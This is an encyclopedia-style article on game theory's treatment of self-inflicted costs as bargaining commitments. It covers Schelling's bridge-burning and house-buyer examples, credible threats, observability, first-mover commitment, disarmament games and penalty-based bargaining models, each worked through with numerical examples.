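# Self-inflicted costs as commitments in bargaining and threats

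## Threats, credibility and the uses of making oneself worse off

In the theory of bargaining and conflict, self-damage is any act by which an agent lowers its own payoffs or removes its own options, either immediately or if some condition is met. A general who burns the only bridge behind the army does this, and so does a politician who makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Both may end up better off, because an opponent who sees the loss may decide to yield. Most models of how this works come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

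The modern treatment begins with the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself, and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

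Making oneself worse off is a puzzling strategy because it cannot help someone who faces a problem alone. A traveller might have several routes home, none of them affected by which one the traveller chooses. Closing a route the traveller would not have taken changes nothing, while closing the best route leaves the traveller worse off. The best of a smaller set of options can equal the best of a larger set but never beat it, so a rational agent in a fixed environment has no reason to destroy an option. Any gain must come from how another agent responds to the loss.

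One familiar exception concerns people who do not trust themselves. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies savers who want fewer choices because they expect to be tempted, but who also want flexibility because they will learn more about their own needs. Even here, one could say that the saver is playing against another agent, their later self.

### A game with a bridge in it

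*Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a textbook chapter by Osborne (2004), sets the general's problem as an exercise. An army holds an island connected to its mainland by a bridge. A second army decides whether to attack. If it does, the defenders either fight or retreat over the bridge. Each army wants the island, but a fight is the worst outcome for both. Osborne gives only these rankings. The payoffs below are numbers that fit them, with higher numbers for outcomes a player prefers.

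| Outcome | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 0 |
| Attack, defender retreats | 1 | 2 |
| Attack, defender fights | 0 | −1 |

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means working out what the player with the last decision would do and then moving back a step. The defender decides last and would retreat, since retreating yields 1 and fighting yields 0. The attacker foresees this and attacks, getting 2 instead of the 0 from staying at home, and the defender ends with 1.

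If the defender burns the bridge before the attacker decides, an attack can lead only to a fight, which gives the attacker −1. Staying at home gives the attacker 0, so it stays at home and the defender gets 3. Burning the bridge doesn't raise the defender's payoff from any outcome, so the whole gain of 2 comes from the attacker's decision not to attack.

The difference between two ideas of equilibrium explains why the defender can't keep the bridge and simply announce that it will fight. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is the best available given the others' strategies. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for caring about it: if everyone believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would want to deviate from it.

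With the bridge standing, the game has two Nash equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the attacker attacks and the defender retreats. In the other, the defender plans to fight and the attacker stays away. The second is an equilibrium because the defender loses nothing by planning to fight as long as nobody attacks. But if the attacker did attack, the defender would retreat. Osborne makes the same point with a firm that threatens a price war against any newcomer to its market. Once a newcomer has entered, the firm's only incentive is to accept it, so the threat is not credible.

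A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats by requiring each player's strategy to be optimal after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that never occur when the players follow their strategies. The only equilibrium that meets this requirement is the attack followed by retreat. Reinhard Selten introduced this refinement in 1965, and according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), Schelling's analysis of commitment inspired it.

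The outcome of a dispute can depend on a final decision that nobody expects to reach. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev, 2014), illustrates this with two examples. A challenger may escalate a dispute, the defender may resist or give way, and a challenger who meets resistance may attack or back down. The challenger gets 10 for winning without a fight, 0 for leaving matters alone and −10 for backing down. Attacking gives a weak challenger −12 but a tough one only −1. The Nash equilibria without randomising are the same for both, which seems wrong, since everyone knows that only the tough challenger would really attack. Under backward induction, the weak challenger never escalates, while the tough one escalates and wins 10.

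The weak challenger misses a gain of 10 because war would leave it two points worse off than backing down (−12 rather than −10). If it could lower its own payoff from backing down by three points, it would attack when resisted. The defender would then give way, because it gets −10 from giving way and −12 from war with this challenger. Self-damage can therefore help an aggressor as well as a defender.

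### What the lost option was worth

Having fewer options is only sometimes an advantage in games. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) states that, in two-player games, giving a player extra options can lower that player's payoff in Nash equilibrium. Extra options never lower the payoff the player can guarantee whatever the other side does, or the payoff the player can get by committing to a strategy first.

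In the bridge game, the defender can guarantee itself 1 by planning to retreat across the bridge. Burning the bridge lowers that guarantee to 0. If the defender could bind itself to fight with the bridge still standing, it would already get 3, and burning the bridge would gain it nothing. It benefits from burning the bridge only because it has no other way to commit itself to fighting.

The lower guarantee matters if the attacker might come anyway, perhaps because it has not heard about the bridge or wants the island more than the defender thinks. If the probability of an attack after the burning is *p*, the defender expects 3(1 − *p*), compared with a certain 1 if it had left the bridge intact. Burning the bridge is better only if *p* is below two thirds. The loss has to be visible to keep *p* low. Schelling wrote that a binding device is "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the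 other party can see and understand it.

Players gain by losing an option in a minority of games, but such games are not especially rare. *How often does taking away options help*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a simulation of randomly generated games in which both players choose at the same time. The simulation deleted one option from one player and compared average equilibrium payoffs before and after. The player who lost the option usually gained less than a third of the time, while the other player gained about half the time. As one commenter objected, these rates depend heavily on which games are sampled, and random payoffs are a poor guide to actual conflicts. An agent who can choose which option to destroy, or to destroy none, should also do better than these figures suggest.

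### Threats one would rather not carry out

Schelling distinguished two kinds of statement that are commonly called threats. Someone who says "I will fight if you attack me", and would in fact want to fight, is only describing their own incentives. The harder case is the threat of an act that the threatener "would have no incentive to perform", meant to deter by promising harm to both sides. His examples include massive retaliation for a small encroachment and a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The defender on the island who swears to fight with an open bridge behind it is making this second kind of threat.

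A threatener would like to be bound in advance to carry out its threat, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. If the target (the agent the threat is meant to influence) defies it, the threatener would like to be free again, since carrying out the threat would now only leave it worse off. The target can work this out, so the threatener needs a commitment, which is an act that fixes or changes one's later choice and that others can see before they choose. In Schelling's account, the threatener must either rearrange its incentives or display them, so that the target believes the threatener would have reason to go through with the act. He also allowed for pretence, such as feigning a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage, but thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

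He described the result with a phrase from accident law. Under the doctrine of the "last clear chance", liability depends on who could still have prevented the accident after the other party no longer could. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop, and whose rival realises it, leaves the rival with the last clear chance to avoid a crash. Burning the bridge likewise leaves the attacker with the last clear chance to avoid a battle.

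A deterrent threat also differs from moving first. When two people haggle over a price, either can win by being the first to fix a figure, because the other must then take it or leave it. The defender on the island must instead commit to a reaction, fighting if attacked and doing nothing otherwise. Destroying the bridge achieves this because the bridge matters only after an attack.

A threat does not always have to be certain to deter. If the attacker thinks the defender will fight with probability *q*, it expects 2(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 2 − 3*q*, from attacking, so any *q* above two thirds deters it. The Academy explains that Schelling preferred a threat that leaves something to chance because the threatener's smaller expected loss makes the threat easier to believe, and because it does less damage if the adversary turns out to be impossible to deter. The threat also doesn't have to hurt the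 target more than the threatener. In Schelling's example, a driver's threat to smash an old car with a new one may succeed if the other driver believes it.

Self-damage is not the only way to make a threat credible. Myerson describes two players who meet twice. In the first round, each gets 30 if both are friendly, but either could get 50 by cheating a friendly partner. In the second round, they can settle into a good relationship worth 50 to each or a bad one worth 20. Each threatens to make the second round a bad one if the other cheats in the first. The threatener would also lose 30 by carrying this out, but the threat is credible without any device to enforce it, because a player who expects hostility in the second round does best by being hostile too. A player who cheats gains 20 now but loses 30 later, so neither cheats. This works only if the players will meet again and their later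 relationship could be either good or bad. Burning a bridge seems most useful when the parties have no such future or care too little about it.

### Forms of self-damage

Ways of harming oneself for advantage differ in who suffers the harm, when they suffer it, and what it changes. The harm can change the agent's later incentives, the target's beliefs about the agent, or what the target stands to lose.

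| Form | Who pays, and when | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up an option | The agent, if it later needs the option | The agent's incentives | An army burns its bridge |
| Penalty for backing down | The agent, only if it retreats from its stated position | The agent's incentives, and sometimes the target's beliefs | A house buyer bets a third party that he will not exceed a set price |
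| Cost paid in advance ("burning money") | The agent, before the main interaction and whatever follows | The target's beliefs | A state holds expensive military exercises |
| Destruction of shared gains | Both sides, usually for as long as they fail to agree | The target's losses from holding out | A union strikes |
| Threatened harm to oneself | The agent, if the target refuses; the target too, if it cares about the agent or the harm spreads | The target's losses from refusing | A man says he will stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 |

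The contrast between penalties and money burnt in advance is central to work on deterrence between states. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state that burns money loses it whatever happens next, while a state that has attached a penalty to its own retreat incurs it only if it is challenged and backs down. Suppose the defender on the island sets such a penalty at 1.5. Retreating now gives −0.5 and fighting still gives 0, so the defender would fight, and the attacker stays at home. The defender gets its full 3 and never incurs the penalty. A penalty of 0.5 would leave the defender worse off, because it would still retreat and would end with 0.5 instead of 1.

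Burning money does not deter the attacker in this game. If the defender publicly wastes 0.5 at the start, all of its payoffs fall by the same amount, so it still prefers retreat to fighting and the attacker still comes. Such waste can help only if the attacker is unsure of the defender's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight rather than yield. A resolute defender might then waste an amount that an irresolute one would not find worth matching. Sawada and colleagues point out that a penalty for backing down can work the same way if it deters irresolute defenders from imitating resolute ones. A large enough penalty also gives an irresolute defender a new reason to fight.

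Destroying shared gains can deter an attack by reducing what the attacker stands to win. Suppose the defender can wreck the island's harbour, which lowers the island's value by the same amount for whoever holds it. To deter an attack by wrecking the harbour in advance, the defender must destroy more than 2 of the island's value. That leaves it with less than 1, so it would have done better to retreat. The defender can instead threaten to wreck the harbour as it retreats. The attacker then faces the loss only if it attacks, and the defender keeps an undamaged island if it does not. The threat is believable as long as the departing army loses nothing by carrying it out.

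The defender would gain nothing by threatening to harm itself, because the attacker's payoffs do not depend on how much the defender suffers. Such a threat can work only if the target loses something when the threatener is hurt.

Many actual cases fall under more than one heading. Schelling mentions a person who visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off. That person has given up control over the explosion and ensured that an assailant would die in it. He also cites "coercive deficiency", Arthur Smithies's term for the tactic in which a government office deliberately spends its annual budget early so that its need for more money becomes irresistible. The office can no longer get by on its original budget, and its funder must choose between paying more and bearing the consequences of the office's failure.

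## Giving up one's own options

Removing an option influences an opponent only if the removal is irreversible and the opponent sees it, understands it, and can still change course. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) mentions trucks with a sign that reads "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". A driver who can't open the truck can't hand over its contents, so a robber who has read the sign gains nothing by threatening the driver. Without the sign, the robber might not learn about the lock until after making the threat.

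In the bridge game, one of these conditions fails if the defender burns the bridge but keeps some boats. The defending army would leave by boat if attacked, so an attacker who knows about the boats will come. In Schelling's example of an option that stays removed, an agent's board has authorised a price of $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months. If the directors could approve a higher price by telephone, the seller would wait for them to do so. Schelling warned that contracts with third parties are often less final than they look, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

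A defender who knows that nobody is watching has no reason to burn the bridge, so an attacker who cannot see it should assume that it is still standing. An attacker who does see the fire may take it for an accident or assume that the defending army has another way out. Schelling noted that someone who is known not to recognise a binding oath may be at an advantage, because the oath cannot pressure them. Vague commitments have a related weakness. If a threat does not specify exactly what will trigger it, both sides will have an interest in deciding that the trigger has not occurred, whereas a burned bridge leaves less room for interpretation.

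A commitment has to be made while the opponent can still yield. If the attacking fleet has already sailed with orders that nobody can recall, defenders who burn the bridge behind them only lose their chance to retreat and have to fight. Schelling gives the example of traffic police, who carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver is already committed when the driver starts making threats. If both sides commit at the same moment, they can end up in a fight that neither wanted.

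### When burning the bridge pays

When burning the bridge cost nothing, it paid as long as the chance of an attack afterwards was below two thirds. Suppose that it also costs the defender *k*. The defender then gets 3 − *k* if no attack comes and −*k* if it has to fight, or 3(1 − *q*) − *k* on average when the chance of an attack is *q*. Retreating over an intact bridge still gives 1, so burning is better if

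3(1 − *q*) − *k* > 1, or *q* < (2 − *k*)/3.

If the bridge is worth 0.5, the defender should burn it only if *q*, the chance of an attack afterwards, is below one half. The defender expects 1.6 from burning it at *q* = 0.3, but only 0.7 at *q* = 0.6. If the bridge is worth 2 or more, the defender should never burn it, even if doing so would certainly keep the attacker away.

This calculation favours burning the bridge because it assumes that the attacker would otherwise certainly have come. If an attack on the intact island had probability *r*, leaving the bridge alone would give the defender 3 − 2*r*, and burning it would be better only if 3*q* + *k* < 2*r*. With *r* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.5, burning has to reduce the chance of an attack to below about 23 per cent. A defender who is unsure whether anyone is coming therefore has much less reason to burn the bridge.

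### Imperfect observation

Theorists disagree about how clearly the opponent has to see the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first. The same argument applies to the bridge. Suppose the attacker's scouts occasionally make mistakes and the attacker expects the defender to burn the bridge for certain. If the scouts report an intact bridge, the attacker will assume they are wrong and stay at home. The defender can then keep the bridge, save *k* and still face no attack. Burning for certain is therefore not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium without randomising is the original one, in which the defender keeps the bridge and the attacker attacks.

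The conclusion is much weaker once the players can randomise. If the scouts are wrong 2 per cent of the time and *k* is 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which the defender burns the bridge about 99 per cent of the time. The attacker stays away if the scouts report a burnt bridge, and attacks about 26 per cent of the time if they report an intact one. The defender's expected payoff is about 2.48, compared with 2.5 if the scouts never made mistakes. The attacker has a reason to act on the scouts' report because the defender occasionally leaves the bridge standing.

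*Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, which differed in how accurate the second player's information was. Experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction.

A similar problem arises if the opponent must bear a small cost to check whether the commitment was made. An attacker who is sure that the bridge is gone won't pay for scouts, and a defender who knows that no scouts are coming won't burn it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, such a cost leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the commitment were invisible. Commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. Both negative results hold only if the opponent trusts its theory of the other side enough to ignore the evidence or not to collect it, and most people don't seem to behave that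 way.

### Moving first

The most extreme way to give up options is to keep only one. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to one action, and a follower observes it and chooses the best reply. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) gives an example with two identical firms. The price is 4 minus total output, and producing *x* units costs a firm 3*x* − 0.4*x*². If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 5/11 of a unit and earns about 0.12. If one firm can commit before the other chooses, it produces 1 unit. Its rival's best reply is to produce nothing, and the leader earns 0.4.

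Once the rival has stayed out, the leader could earn slightly more by cutting its output to about 0.83. But a rival that expected this cut would not stay out. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) therefore requires that the leader have no way to back out of its commitment.

Moving first can also be a disadvantage. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who publicly commits to heads is certain to lose, whereas players who choose at the same time and at random each expect 0. That player can avoid the certain loss by committing to toss a coin instead. The other player then knows the odds but not the result, so the player who commits still expects 0.

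von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showed that this protection is general in two-player games with finitely many options. A leader who can commit to any mixed strategy, meaning any set of probabilities over its options, has equilibrium payoffs that are, as a set, at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs when both players move at once. The same is true of correlated equilibria, in which a shared random device gives each player a private recommendation. The result compares sets because a follower with several equally good replies can leave the leader with a range of possible payoffs. With three or more players, most of these conclusions fail.

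A mixed commitment can do much more than prevent losses. Consider a tax office that can audit a taxpayer or not, with the office's payoff first in each cell:

| | Taxpayer is honest | Taxpayer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Office audits | −1, 0 | −2, −3 |
| Office does not audit | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |

If both choose at once, the office audits a quarter of the time, the taxpayer cheats a third of the time, and the office's expected payoff is −1.33. Committing to audit everyone keeps the taxpayer honest and gives the office −1. Committing to audit 30 per cent of the time gives the office −0.3 and still keeps the taxpayer honest, because cheating then has an expected payoff of −0.2. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* shows that a leader in a finite game without ties can improve on all its Nash payoffs only by committing to a mixed strategy.

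The office would like to push the audit rate down towards 25 per cent, but at exactly that rate the taxpayer does equally well by cheating or staying honest. The office gets −0.25 if the taxpayer stays honest and −3.5 if not. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that this fragility is typical of the best mixed commitments. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a unique best commitment, and it is either pure, in which case the follower has only one best reply, or mixed, in which case the follower has another equally good reply that would hurt the leader. Anyone using a mixed commitment should therefore give up a little of the theoretical gain for a margin of safety, as the office does by auditing at 30 per cent.

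A probability is also harder to observe than a burnt bridge. If the true audit rate is 30 per cent, a taxpayer who knows what happened to five other tax returns will see no audits about 17 per cent of the time. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) includes a game in which the leader loses its advantage if the follower can learn from only a limited number of observations.

### Keeping more than one option

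Generals who burn bridges usually rule out only retreat and leave their other options open. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) studied what happens when both players can limit their options in this way. The players first restrict themselves, publicly and at the same time, to ranges of numbers, such as tax rates or levels of output. Each then chooses a number from their own range.

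Players would gain little if they could only commit to one number or stay completely free, because the only possible results would be the original Nash equilibria and some of the outcomes in which one player leads and the other follows. Committing to a range allows many more results because an option that a player keeps but does not expect to use can serve as a threat. Unlike a player committed to one number, a player with a range can still respond if the rival chooses an unexpected range.

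Giving up options can also make cooperation possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play twice, both will defect in the second round because nothing follows it. They therefore have no reason to cooperate in the first round either, and each ends up with a total of 2. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) showed that players who can rule out some of their own strategies in advance can reach efficient outcomes in such finitely repeated games.

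Suppose each player publicly keeps only two plans for the two rounds. One is to defect twice, and the other is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's first move. If both follow the copying plan, each gets 6, and a player who switched to defecting twice would get only 5. Now suppose one player instead keeps only the plan of cooperating first and then defecting, which would earn 7 against a copier. The opponent will see this choice and defect twice, leaving that player with 1. If the opponent had kept only the copying plan, it could not have responded this way, and the player would have earned the 7.

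Players can achieve only some results with ranges. When Bade and colleagues' players reach a result that was not already a Nash equilibrium, at least one of them is at the edge of its range. In a tax treaty, this might be a country that would cut its rate further if the treaty allowed it. Bade and colleagues showed in the published 2009 version that some games have results that both players prefer to every original Nash equilibrium. However, they found in the 2006 version that the players generally cannot reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can be made better off without hurting the other. Committing in several steps instead of one does not help.

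A player who must choose from a poor selection of commitments can end up worse off than with no commitment at all. In Bizzotto and colleagues' example, the leading firm must first promise either to produce more than 1/8 but no more than 1/3, or to produce an amount outside that range. If it promises to stay outside the range, one equilibrium is the ordinary output of 5/11, which earns it about 0.12. In another, the rival expects the leader to produce only 1/8 and produces so much itself that 1/8 is the leader's best remaining choice, which earns the leader about 0.02. A leader that expects the second equilibrium will instead promise to stay within the range, produce 1/3 and earn about 0.08. If it could make no promise, it could secure at least its worst payoff from the ordinary simultaneous game, which here is about 0.12.

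### Disarming in turn

In the examples with a bridge or a leading firm, one side gains at the other's expense. Players can also give up options for mutual benefit, as states do when they disarm. Deng and Conitzer (2017) modelled this in *Disarmament Games*, where two players take turns permanently giving up options. When one declines to give up any more, they play the game that remains.

In a single prisoner's dilemma this process fails immediately, because whoever gives up defection first will face an opponent who still defects. Deng and Conitzer's example adds a third option, called Painful, that is bad for both sides:

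| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

At the start both players defect and get 1. Suppose Row gives up defection. If Column keeps defection, Column will defect, Row's best reply is Painful, and each gets 0.5. If Column also gives it up, cooperating becomes each player's best choice whatever the other does, and each gets 3. Column therefore gives up defection too, and Row, who can foresee this, is willing to go first. The plan depends on Row keeping Painful, because if Row could only cooperate, Column would keep defection and get 4.

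Deng and Conitzer found that a sequence of renunciations can be sustained in Nash equilibrium if, at every step, the player whose turn it is cannot guarantee itself more by stopping than it will get at the end. In the example, Row's threat is credible because Row would want to play Painful against a defecting Column. But the test is only for Nash equilibrium, so sequences in other games may pass it by relying on empty threats. Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Sequential commitment games*, avoid this problem with a different procedure, in which players make voluntary commitments in a prescribed order. For two players with strict preferences over the outcomes, they found an order whose unique subgame perfect equilibrium always gives an efficient outcome.

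Finding a workable sequence is harder than checking one. Deng and Conitzer proved that the search is NP-complete even with a limit of three steps, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in all cases as the number of options grows. *Disarmament Games With Resource* reaches the same conclusion for a more realistic version in which a player gives up a resource, such as a weapon, and so loses every option that uses it.

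Partial disarmament is easier to arrange. Players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma could take turns lowering the maximum probability with which they may defect. If they knew which reduction was the last, the player due to make it would refuse, so the player before would refuse too, and so on back to the first step. Deng and Conitzer therefore add a random chance, after each step, that disarmament stops and the game is played. Suppose that chance is one third and each step halves a player's maximum. Neither player then gains by refusing to continue. The player who starts expects a payoff of about 1.64 and the other expects 2.5, compared with 1 each without disarmament. As the chance of stopping falls towards zero, both payoffs approach 3. In general, for any feasible pair of payoffs above what each player could guarantee alone, this method can give the players approximately those payoffs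 or more.

All of this assumes that the players will settle on the expected equilibrium. In games with several equilibria they may not, and a player who gives up an option could end up in a worse one. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) ask when disarmament is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves nobody worse off however the players would have played the original game. They assume that players never use an option that is strictly worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that players play games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

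Under these assumptions, one first deletes the options that players would never use from both the game before disarmament and the game after it. Disarmament can then be safe in two ways, both of which require some real improvement. Either every outcome that remains after disarmament is at least as good for everyone as every outcome that remained before, or the two games have the same structure and each outcome is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart. In the game with Painful, it is safe for both players to give up defection because this replaces guaranteed payoffs of 1, 1 with guaranteed payoffs of 3, 3.

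Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example of a seaway dispute, which they use to illustrate a different kind of promise, fails the test. Two countries can each claim either the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and either back the claim with a navy or merely announce it. They would normally claim only the disputed part. If both gave up that option, a country that sent its navy against a mere announcement would win 8 instead of 5, but each country would lose 100 instead of 10 in a naval war. Whether they gain depends on how likely they are to fight.

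Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed that checking whether a proposed disarmament is safe is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the labels on their points. Computer scientists generally believe this problem is harder than those with fast solutions but easier than NP-complete ones. Deciding whether a game has any safe disarmament at all is NP-complete, even with two players, only one of whom can disarm. The difficulty comes from comparing the structure of large games, but it is quick to check whether every remaining outcome beats every earlier one, as in the game with Painful.

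## Attaching a penalty to one's own retreat

A bargainer who cannot remove the option of retreating may be able to make it expensive. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Suppose the seller would accept slightly less than $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is his limit, but a seller who knows how much he wants the house will expect him to pay $19,000 rather than lose it. So the buyer bets a third party $5,000, in an enforceable contract, that he will pay no more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract.

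The buyer values the house at $20,000 and has bet $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for it. If he buys at a price *P* of $16,000 or less, he gains 20,000 − *P*, as he would have without the bet. At any higher price he loses the bet, and his gain is 15,000 − *P*, which is negative, so he would rather walk away. The seller can sell for $16,000 or not sell at all, and therefore sells. The buyer gains $4,000 and never pays the forfeit. Schelling allowed for one exception, a seller so enraged that they withhold the house out of spite.

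The buyer could also make $16,000 his true limit by wanting the house less. If he likes it because it is near his business, he could move the business, so that the house is worth only that much to him. But then he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. The bet is better because it lowers his payoff only if he pays more than $16,000.

With a forfeit of *F*, the buyer will refuse any price above both $16,000 and $20,000 − *F*, so a forfeit of at least $4,000 is enough to rule out every price above $16,000. The extra $1,000 in Schelling's example is a margin of safety in case the seller slightly overestimates what the house is worth to the buyer. A forfeit of $3,000 would be too small, because the buyer would still pay up to $17,000. A stubborn seller could hold out for almost that much, and after paying the forfeit the buyer would gain almost nothing from the purchase.

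The bet can also prevent a sale that would have benefited both sides. If the seller's minimum is $17,000, no price will suit them both once the bet is made. Suppose that without the bet they would certainly have settled on $18,000. The bet then raises the buyer's gain from $2,000 to $4,000 if the seller can accept $16,000, and cuts it to zero otherwise. The bet is worth making only if the chance that the seller can accept $16,000 is above one half.

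### Buying off the third party

The third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The seller can therefore offer him, say, $100 to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. If he believes the threat, he will take the $100, and the buyer will again be willing to pay up to $20,000.

Schelling explained this weakness by distinguishing a "transfer cost" from a "real cost". The forfeit is a transfer because the third party would gain the $5,000 that the buyer lost. If all three can negotiate together, the total gain from a sale is unchanged, and the buyer has only added someone to the negotiation. A real cost is one that nobody receives. If the seller had to spend $4,000 on travel to find the third party, buying him off would not be profitable, because the price can't rise by more than $4,000.

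One remedy is to bet with many people. The buyer could make fifty bets of $100 each. If the seller had to spend $100 to find and negotiate with each person, cancelling all the bets would cost $5,000, more than the seller could gain. The buyer could also use a third party with "a reputation for never renegotiating". Schelling imagined institutions that specialise in such contracts and depend on that reputation. They would lose more in future business by releasing one client than a single seller could offer them.

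Without such obstacles, a contract with a third party may leave the bargainer worse off. In *Commitments with Third Parties*, Green (1992) studied a bargainer who signs a contract with an agent before negotiating freely with both the agent and the opponent. He found that the bargainer can never do better than by negotiating alone. The opponent can even use some contracts to the bargainer's disadvantage by offering the agent a second contract on top of the first. The bargainer benefits only by cutting off communication with the agent, or between the agent and the opponent.

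The third party's ignorance can also protect the contract. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) describes a game in which one player makes a low or a high offer, worth 1 or 3 to a second player, who gets 0 if she rejects it. She would normally accept either, so the first player makes the low offer. If she signs a contract to pay a third party 0.5 when she accepts an offer and to receive 0.5 from him when she rejects it, a low offer leaves her with 0.5 either way, so she is willing to reject it. Accepting the high offer gives her 2.5.

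If the third party can see that the offer was low, he and the second player will agree to cancel the contract, since accepting the offer gives them 1 to share and rejecting it gives them nothing. The first player foresees this and makes the low offer after all. If the third party sees only whether she accepts, he cannot tell whether she wants new terms because the offer was low or because she is trying to avoid paying him after a high one. If he assumes the offer was high, he will insist on his 0.5, and she gains nothing by changing the contract. There is then an equilibrium in which she gets the high offer.

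Gerratana and Koçkesen show with a second example that this does not work in every game. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, found that information matters in a similar way when a firm signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. If the firm and the workers can revise the contract after the rival enters, it can deter entry only if one of them has private information.

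### Penalties that grow with the concession

The house buyer pays the same forfeit whether he exceeds his limit by $1 or by $3,000, but in many negotiations a small retreat carries a smaller penalty than a large one. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) models penalties that grow with the size of the retreat. Two players first demand shares of a fixed total at the same time. A player who ends up with less than they demanded incurs a penalty for revoking the demand, which rises with the shortfall. The model then divides the total according to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no agreement, net of any penalties.

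Suppose a union and an employer are dividing $120, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The union pays a penalty of $3 for every dollar it falls short of its demand, and the employer pays $1 for every dollar it falls short of its own. Conceding a dollar therefore costs the union $4 and the employer $2, including the dollar itself.

If each demands $60, the union can gain by asking for $64. The demands then exceed the total by $4. If the union gave way, it would have $48 after its penalty and the employer would have $60, a product of 2,880. If the employer gave way, the union would have $64 and the employer $52, a product of 3,328. Under the Nash solution, the employer therefore concedes the whole $4.

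The union can gain in this way until conceding a dollar would cost each side the same proportion of its payoff. That happens when the union demands $80 and the employer $40, because the union would lose $4 out of $80 and the employer $2 out of $40. If the union demanded $84 instead, the Nash solution would give it $81.50. Its penalty for falling $2.50 short would be $7.50, leaving it with $74, so it does better by asking for $80. The employer would also lose by asking for more than $40.

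If *k* is a side's penalty per dollar conceded, the equilibrium condition is

union's share / employer's share = (1 + *k* of union) / (1 + *k* of employer).

When both penalties are 1, each side gets $60. Raising the union's penalty to 3 raises its share to $80, but if the employer's penalty also rises to 3, each side gets $60 again. Neither side incurs a penalty in these equilibria, because the demands total exactly $120. Muthoo proved that the equilibrium is unique for a wider class of penalties, and that a player's share always rises with their own marginal cost of revoking. Even a small increase helps, whereas the house buyer needed a penalty large enough to make him walk away. The difference arises because the Nash solution depends on how much each concession would hurt.

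### What happens when demands clash

The Nash solution does not describe what either side does once their demands are incompatible. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaced it with a further move in which each side simultaneously chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves for it. A side that accepts incurs its penalty, and if both stick, neither gets anything.

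This version allows a range of divisions. The employer's share divided by the union's must lie between *k*ᴱ/(1 + *k*ᵁ) and (1 + *k*ᴱ)/*k*ᵁ, where *k*ᵁ and *k*ᴱ are the union's and the employer's penalties per dollar. The table shows the results of both models for the $120.

| Union's penalty | Employer's penalty | Union's share in Muthoo's model | Union's share in Dutta's one-round model |
|---|---|---|---|
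| 1 | 1 | $60 | $40 to $80 |
| 3 | 1 | $80 | $72 to $96 |
| 3 | 3 | $60 | About $51 to $69 |
| 30 | 10 | About $89 | About $88 to $91 |

A higher penalty raises both ends of a side's range and narrows the range. If both penalties keep rising in a three-to-one ratio, the union's range shrinks towards $90.

The upper limit exists because too large a demand strengthens the opponent's commitment. With penalties of 3 and 1, suppose the union demanded $100 and left the employer $20. The employer could then demand $42, and the two demands would exceed the total by $22. Accepting $20 would leave the employer with −$2 after its penalty, so it would prefer no agreement. The union could accept the remaining $78 and still have $12 after a penalty of $66, so the union would give way. A smaller demand would have left the employer enough to make conceding worthwhile.

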